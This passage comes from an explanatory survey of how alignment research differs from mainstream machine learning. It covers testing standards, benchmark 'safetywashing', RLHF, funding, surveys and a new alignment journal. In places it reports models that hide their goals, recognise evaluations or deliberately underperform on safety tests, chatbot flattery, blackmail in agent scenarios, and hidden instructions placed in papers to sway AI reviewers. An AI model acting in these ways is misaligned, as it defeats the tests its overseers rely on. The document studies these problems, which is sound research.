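A calculation with invented numbers shows why passing a test would then tell developers so little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model passes the test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model hides its goals badly and passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to

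(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2%

If it hides them well and also passes 99% of the time, the chance stays at 10%. Good results from models that are bad at hiding them are evidence about those models, but Hubinger argues that developers cannot assume the same test will be as informative later.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* objects that there is already evidence about the hard part, because existing systems show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. The commenter also thinks reinforcement learning selects for dangerous goals too weakly to overcome a model's benign starting point. That is plausible given how models were trained in 2025, but it becomes less plausible as companies train models more on long tasks, which Hubinger expects them to do because such models would be valuable.

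Continuity helps the optimists only if models that hide their goals badly appear before models that hide them well, and if developers recognise the early cases. Hubinger reports signs that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. According to Singh, Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Google DeepMind's programme also leaves superintelligence to later research, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems may have replaced the human researchers by then.

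## How the questions, assumptions and standards of proof differ

A test shows how a system will behave only if the system behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Mainstream machine learning researchers can usually take this for granted, because an image classifier gains nothing by recognising a test. Hubinger worries that a model with long-term goals would gain from recognising one, and most of the research agendas allow for this possibility in some form. The agendas also differ from mainstream machine learning, and from one another, in who can check the system's answers, how much failure they tolerate and where the objective comes from.

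| Research | System studied | Who can judge its output | Might it work against its tests? | Standard | What counts as a result | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream machine learning | Existing models | Anyone with the correct answers | Rarely considered | Average | A better score on a shared test | Given |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Idealised future agents | Possibly nobody | Yes | Worst case | A definition or theorem | Part of the problem |
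| The two agendas of 2016 | Current methods and stronger versions of them | People, but not always often or reliably | Yes for MIRI, seldom for *Concrete Problems* | Worst case for MIRI, mostly average for *Concrete Problems* | A guarantee for MIRI, an experiment for *Concrete Problems* | Part of the problem |
| Assistance games | One person and one assistant | The person, imperfectly | Only where this seems to serve the person | Average | A best strategy, or a more helpful assistant | The main problem |
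| Debate and amplification | Existing models in place of stronger ones | People with AI help | Yes | Worst case in theorems, average in experiments | A theorem, or a more accurate judge | Supplied by the judge |
| Superalignment | Existing models in place of stronger ones | A weaker supervisor | Yes in the plan, not in the first experiments | Average | A better score despite poor labels | Given, but with unreliable labels |
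| Alignment Research Center | Any network, however capable | Possibly nobody | Yes | Mostly worst case | A method that survives every counterexample, or an efficient estimate | Part of the problem |
| Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI | Future systems behind a checker | A verifier or a trained predictor | Yes | Worst case within a model | A proven limit on risk | Part of the problem |
| AI companies' programmes | Today's models and the next generation | People with AI help | Yes | Both | An audit, a monitor or a safety case | Chosen by the developer, but the model may learn another |

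Mainstream machine learning researchers start with a given objective. A researcher who wants to detect tumours, for example, accepts the doctors' labels and looks for a network that reproduces them. Researchers following the 2016 agendas ask whether such an objective captures what people want, and in an assistance game the machine has to work out the objective. Researchers on debate and superalignment mostly assume that people would recognise a good answer if they understood it, and look for ways to train a system when people don't understand its answers. The companies' safety teams add that a model trained on a good objective may still learn to pursue a different one.

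Researchers who expect to lose the ability to check answers need a way to experiment before that happens. One way is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. A non-expert supervises a model that is better than she is at a task but worse than an expert, and the expert marks the result. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains the hope that methods which succeed here will also succeed where no expert exists. Many debate and weak-to-strong experiments have a similar design, with a strong model, a weak judge and answers that only the experimenters know, so the experimenters can report accuracy as other machine learning researchers do. But these experiments can't test whether a method will still work when no expert can check the answers. MIRI and ARC avoid this problem by looking for arguments that cover any system, though those arguments may not describe the systems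 people build.

When MIRI wrote its first agenda, a system that worked against its tests was hypothetical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some models show signs of recognising evaluations, which makes some of the results harder to trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to pass a safety test. It also describes a familiar fault of mainstream benchmarks, which is that models may have seen the questions during training. New questions would fix that fault, but would do much less about a model that can recognise a test from how its developers set it up.

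### Showing that something will not happen

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reduces the differences to two asymmetries. Mainstream researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something, even under pressure. Mainstream researchers also report average performance, while alignment researchers have to limit the worst outcome. Navaie treats the asymmetries as independent, which gives four kinds of claim. The invented examples below concern a program that repairs software.

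| | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an ability | It repairs 80% of the bugs in a test set | It repairs at least 60% of bugs in every programming language |
| Absence of harm | It deletes the wrong file in one run in 10,000 | No instruction can make it delete the wrong file |

One success can show that an ability exists, but showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. If a program fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing n runs without a failure is

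(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Navaie says aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would support that figure only after about three billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers also have to analyse the design.

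Navaie does not propose the same number for AI, because nobody has comparable failure statistics or a complete list of the ways a system could fail. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a model's performance depends heavily on the examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous. A model that fails at a dangerous task with one prompt may succeed with a better one.

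To see whether alignment papers meet such standards, Navaie checked ten of them for five practices.

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discloses enough for others to examine the work | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Reports its results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
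| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |

The four papers with worst-case results were all about red-teaming or robustness, where researchers study attacks. None of the six papers on RLHF or interpretability reported any.

Navaie calls this a pilot. It had only one coder, its intervals are wide, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is still under way. The zero for independent verification is also partly a result of the counting rule. A paper passed only if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its own central claim, and few papers could cite a replication on the day they came out. Later checks would not count, such as other researchers' replication of the model with a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues trained. The pilot suggests that alignment papers fall short of a demanding standard, but it included no mainstream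 papers, so it can't show whether alignment papers do worse than those. Navaie says that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI too.

### Worst cases in mainstream research

Learning theory, the mathematical study of machine learning, is full of guarantees that hold for any source of data. Suppose a program chooses among H possible rules after seeing n random examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every rule on new examples differs from its error rate on the old ones by at most

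√(ln(2H/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, this is about 2.5 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any source of examples, but it limits only the average error rate, and only for new examples from the same source. KWIK learning, which MIRI took from mainstream research, is stricter, because it allows no wrong answers even when the source changes.

Robustness researchers also consider worst cases. MIRI gives an example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in which an image classifier labelled a picture a panda with 57% confidence, then a gibbon with 99% confidence after they made a tiny, carefully chosen change to it. Researchers trying to prevent such errors look for the most damaging change to each picture, within a fixed limit, and then average the errors over all the pictures. Security researchers likewise assume that an attacker will look for the weakest point.

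In most adversarial robustness research, the attacker is outside the system, and researchers decide in advance what the attacker can do, such as how much each pixel can be altered. ARC and MIRI worry that the system itself may exploit gaps in its training, and they can't list everything it might do. This makes their worst case much harder to define, and neither group has a guarantee that covers it for a working system.

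Much alignment research, however, reports averages. Burns and colleagues measured how much of a performance gap a student model recovered, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of a house a player and an assistant completed. The goal in an assistance game is, by definition, to maximise average reward. Even ARC now judges its estimates by their squared error, averaged over many questions about a network. Alignment researchers therefore differ among themselves over whether to use the average or the worst case almost as much as they differ from mainstream researchers. A clearer difference from mainstream research is that alignment researchers consider whether a system might work against its tests.

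### How RLHF became ordinary training

RLHF started as alignment research and is now a standard way to train commercial products. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They built the method largely from existing tools, including an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward network gives each output a score r and predicts that a person will prefer output A to output B with probability

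1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Chess ratings use a similar formula. If A scores 2 points more than B, the network predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit people's actual choices.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models, including ChatGPT in 2022. The method suits language models because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, people can judge a complicated answer more easily than they can write a good one. Mainstream researchers and companies have since developed variants. In one, an AI system makes the comparisons instead of people. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning.

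Alignment researchers then studied these products, including the way chatbots flattered their users. They also used the networks that predict people's preferences as test cases for weak-to-strong training and for audits of hidden objectives.

It is hard to say how much of RLHF's success counts as progress on alignment. A model that follows instructions does more of what its users intend, but it is also a better product. Because people tend to prefer cleverer answers, training on their preferences may reward general ability as well as obedience.

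### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of overlap in safety benchmarks. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score per model. They weighted the benchmarks so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

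| What a high score should indicate | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long texts, used to study scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Expert scientific knowledge, used to study scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
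| Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoidance of harm to others in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Willingness to disagree with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.4 as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and present the improvement as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Other safety benchmarks correlated negatively with capability, because more capable models were more likely to agree with a mistaken user and knew more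 that could help someone make a weapon.

Sometimes the scoring rule produces the correlation. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always has the same confidence in its answers, this is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, while an overconfident model that is 99% sure and right 95% of the time scores better, at about 0.05, because it is more accurate. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure without the second term.

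A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful in an experiment. If researchers test the same judge on GPQA questions with and without a debate, differences in ability can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but expect people to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened with early measures of robustness.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to safety research in machine learning, because its verbal arguments did not predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. They accept that speculation can identify possible failures, and give corrigibility as an example. The correlations don't support their broad conclusion about alignment theory, because they tested benchmarks on existing models and left out areas without established benchmarks, such as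 transparency. Much of alignment theory is about failures that no benchmark yet measures.

Two later studies found a more complicated pattern. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, which suggests that their designers meant different things by it. One social bias benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. This fits an earlier result from Ren and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and a version of BBQ in which the text gives the answer. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a commercial model.

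In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, measuring knowledge with GPQA and another test. Across about 20 models, knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When they expanded the group to about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. The study is small and exploratory, and the changes are too uncertain to show a trend, but they are a reason not to expect one fixed relation between capability and safety.

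The scoring rules were again part of the problem. In R-Judge, a model has to identify which records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. Testing more models would not fix this fault.

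### Where the field ends

Methods and benchmarks move easily between the two fields, so some researchers doubt that safety needs to be separate. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering already practised for aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that research on keeping learning agents within limits closely resembles control theory, research on dependable classifiers resembles reliability engineering, and research on adversarial attacks resembles cybersecurity. They worry that presenting safety as a matter of human survival excludes researchers with other motives and makes people who doubt the danger resist safety measures.

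Their review shows that much safety research requires no view about smarter-than-human systems, and that the agendas are unusual. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers in data, while the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which includes work on corrigibility. The search affected these proportions, because it included the word "robust", ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints. Navaie also points out that, unlike in ordinary engineering, an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. Engineers' methods for handling rare failures may carry over to AI, but their inspections assume that the item being tested, such as an aircraft part, won't behave differently because it is being tested.

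Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety is narrower in practice than its definition. Many researchers would agree that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Yet they often use the term mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause, which leaves work on bias, privacy and misinformation at the edge of the field or outside it. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues' paper on guaranteed safe AI describes the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend taking the broad definition seriously and judging every project on its merits. They also reject the idea that the field is a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude Bostrom's arguments and proposals to license the training of large models.

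The evidence for the narrow usage consists of quotations and mission statements, which show that it exists but not how common it is. The broad definition would help a government decide whom to consult, but it is less useful for deciding how to test a claim. A researcher who studies biased hiring software can look for harm in existing records, while ARC has to reason about failures that haven't happened yet.

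Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, object that most research on catastrophic risk from AI deals with one user and one system. They compared their agenda with five earlier ones. Four, including both of MIRI's and *Concrete Problems*, did not directly address systems that serve several people with different interests. The fifth, the list of priorities by Russell and colleagues, partly addressed them in its section on law and ethics.

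Critch and Krueger expect that once someone can reliably direct a powerful system, other people will demand a share of the control or build systems of their own. Each system might then do what its owner wants and still cause damage in combination with the others. Their example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading programs owned by competing firms. People may also coordinate without new technical research, as when countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but they think it is wise to prepare technical solutions in advance.

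Most of the later agendas are still open to this objection. The basic assistance game has one person and one robot. Debate adds a second system but usually keeps a single judge. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that several systems can cause trouble even when they all belong to one company. A safety case that considered each of OpenAI's agents separately would not have covered what they did together.

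## How the research communities differ: people, publication and money

Most of the research agendas came from outside universities. MIRI, ARC and LawZero are nonprofits. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification, and AI companies wrote the plans for superalignment and for overseeing their next models. CHAI, at Berkeley, is the main exception, though *Concrete Problems* also had some university authors.

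Mainstream machine learning has moved out of universities too. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a handful of chips, but by 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000. Alignment research differs more in how much of it is done at small nonprofits that depend on a few donors.

### Who does the work and who pays

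By an informal count in September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations, roughly twice as many as in 2022. Nearly 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Few of the groups behind the agendas were large.

| Organisation | Type | Estimated full-time technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | 50 |
| Anthropic | Company | 40 |
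| Google DeepMind | Company | 30 |
| OpenAI | Company | 15 |
| CHAI | University | 10 |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | 10 |
| ARC | Nonprofit | 4 |

These figures are rough guesses, based largely on the organisations' websites. A CHAI researcher thought CHAI's figure should be about 18. The count also missed several Chinese groups and people who study safety in ordinary computer science departments.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety, though only 1,233 of them had written more than one. Papers purely about safety made up less than 3% of the 102,329 papers at those conferences, even though the definition of safety covered much more than smarter-than-human systems.

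The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI and employed Daniel Dewey. The outlet Transformer reported in 2025 that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. That sum covers more than alignment research. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, though the outlet still criticised the field's dependence on a few donors.

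Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. They dominate the field partly because they took the risk seriously early, while US government agencies showed little interest in alignment. They also pay for much of the training of new researchers, including the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which had about 20 times as many applicants in 2025 as in 2022. Some people in the field have since stopped calling themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a forum post, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety.

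Relying on a few donors is risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, but the fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt that year. Government money has since made the field somewhat less dependent on philanthropy. The Alignment Project, for example, has £27 million for research, according to UK AISI, although its backers also include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

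### How the field forms its beliefs

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of the field's epistemic culture, meaning its members' shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, they examined four activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. ARC's prizes for ideas about the diamond problem are an example of the last.

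Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, follow career advice from a forum into a job at an AI company, and keep reading the forum's research while working there. Members spread their ideas as they take jobs in companies, universities and government. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate the field's claims.

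Their account explains how beliefs about AI risk spread, but not whether they are true. Mainstream computer science faces pressures too: *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in the field's publications. AI safety researchers also disagree more than the idea of a single culture suggests. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

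AI safety is also fairly separate from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased hiring software. Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers for 216 terms, used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers on safety, ethics or both. They linked authors who had written papers together, excluding anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same field. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

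Two of the researchers' figures make the division between safety and ethics look less severe. About half of the authors in the network had written on both subjects, judging by the terms in their papers. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but this share was almost as high (86.4%) when the labels were shuffled. It therefore mostly reflects how co-authorship works in general, though the researchers cite it to warn that a few well-connected people hold the fields together.

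Roytburg and Miller trace the division to two complaints. People in AI ethics say speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Engineers say calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. The study does not measure how far safety researchers are from machine learning as a whole, because everyone in the sample had published at one of these conferences. It also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on the agendas first appeared.

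Researchers also disagree about evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, most of whom they recruited through a conference that covers both fields. They asked how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, from the loss of human skills to human extinction. Some methods, such as testing a remedy with users, involved human participants, and others, such as building an automated benchmark, did not. Social researchers preferred the methods with human participants. Technical researchers had a significantly weaker preference for them, and also collaborated less across disciplines.

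Cost is part of the reason for this. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle overall. Some technical researchers also doubted the methods; for example, some thought qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate. The sample probably overrepresents people who already like working across disciplines, so the division in the wider field may be larger. The division matters for proposals such as debate, which researchers often test with AI judges instead of people.

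### What machine learning researchers know and believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Only 111 replied. The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of each concept or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
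|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want on reflection) | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Markov random fields (a type of probability model) | 41% | 44% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the table 37% knew at least a little about it.

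The last row is a reason not to make too much of the others. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples, which is roughly what most machine learning researchers do every day. Yet 43% barely knew the term, so some of those who didn't recognise "scalable oversight" may still have understood the problem.

Respondents also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

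| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
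| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups nearly agree about self-preservation but differ widely on whether people could simply switch a system off and whether AGI is close. Russell and LeCun likewise disagreed most about whether people could correct a system in time. Few respondents were hostile to safety research, and industry researchers were the least likely to call it a waste of time.

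Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about alignment, and suggests explaining the concepts better. That might help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes their lack of concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

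A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts reached thousands of NeurIPS authors. According to Field's summary, about 40% saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI. The survey also included a median forecast of 2061 for AI exceeding human performance, but Field warns that answers even a few years old may be out of date.

### Working outside peer review

Many alignment researchers publish preprints, company reports or posts on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. Mainstream machine learning researchers commonly post preprints too, but they usually also submit the same work to a conference. In 2023 David Krueger, a machine learning professor who works on AI safety, listed the reasons people outside universities had given him for not submitting their work to conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they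 didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

Speed is the main argument for skipping peer review. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time there may be a newer model. Jacob Hilton of ARC, quoted in Transformer, says people who expect AGI within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers. Peer review in computer science also has serious faults. Overworked reviewers hand papers to chatbots, and some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from the chatbots.

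Nonprofits can pursue questions that government funders ignore, and company researchers may get access to models that outsiders can't study, though some company employees have little more access than academics do. Company researchers may have less freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, so people avoided projects they might not be able to publish. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

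The drawbacks of working this way include groupthink, which Summerfield and colleagues warned about in their criticism of research on scheming. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the field's conferences and then rediscover existing methods. Conflicts of interest are also common, because evaluators, grant-makers and company staff often know each other or have worked together. METR evaluates the companies' models, and a founder and several researchers came from those companies. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check this.

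Speed is a strong reason to skip formal review when a paper warns about a model already in use, because the warning may be out of date in months. It is a much weaker reason in mathematics. A theorem about logical induction will still be true next year, and a hidden error in it could mislead people for longer. Such errors can be found without formal review, as when outside theorists corrected prover-estimator debate after studying the proof. But someone has to do the checking, and Navaie's small pilot found no alignment paper that cited independent verification of its main claim.

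### The Alignment Journal

The people who built the Alignment Forum thought they might have started a journal or conference twenty years earlier, but they expected a forum to provide faster and more thorough review. Many in the field later wanted something more formal. In the forum post *Review AI Alignment posts*, one of them said they had hesitated to set up an official process because the field had few shared standards of quality. A commenter doubted that reviewers would be more competent than the authors.

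In 2026 a group led by the managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay launched the Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers. *An alignment journal features and policies* proposes a basic fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and a bonus of $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The journal expects to spend about $3,000 on reviewers per paper, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

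One reviewer receives a bonus, $300 in the draft plan, for summarising the paper's strengths and weaknesses and saying who should read it. The journal publishes this summary alongside the authors' own abstract. Authors who can't accept the summary may withdraw the paper, so a reviewer might soften a criticism to prevent a withdrawal. The organisers tried the system at a 2025 conference and saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers. They admit that payments could cause disputes or look like a way to pocket charitable money, and that some government researchers can't accept payment.

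The Alignment Journal requires a paper to make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. This is almost the opposite of the "iron rule" in mainstream machine learning. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, editors will reject benchmark papers without review, along with papers on training methods whose main merit is a better score. Work on agent foundations and ARC's mathematics would fit easily. Weak-to-strong experiments would need a more general claim, though the journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models.

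The journal may therefore do more to connect alignment with mathematics, economics and philosophy than with mainstream machine learning. For now, it is unlikely to review work on ethics or on how people interact with AI, so it won't do much to reduce the divisions that Roytburg and Miller, and Bo and colleagues, describe.

Many of the people in charge of the Alignment Journal are already prominent in alignment. The editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Vanessa Kosoy, and Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are advisers. A philanthropic fund for AI safety provided most of the first year's money. But the editors also include the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and the Stanford engineering professor Benjamin Van Roy, and the journal plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. By late October 2026, it was open to all submissions, listed four papers under review, and invited researchers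 to nominate themselves as reviewers.
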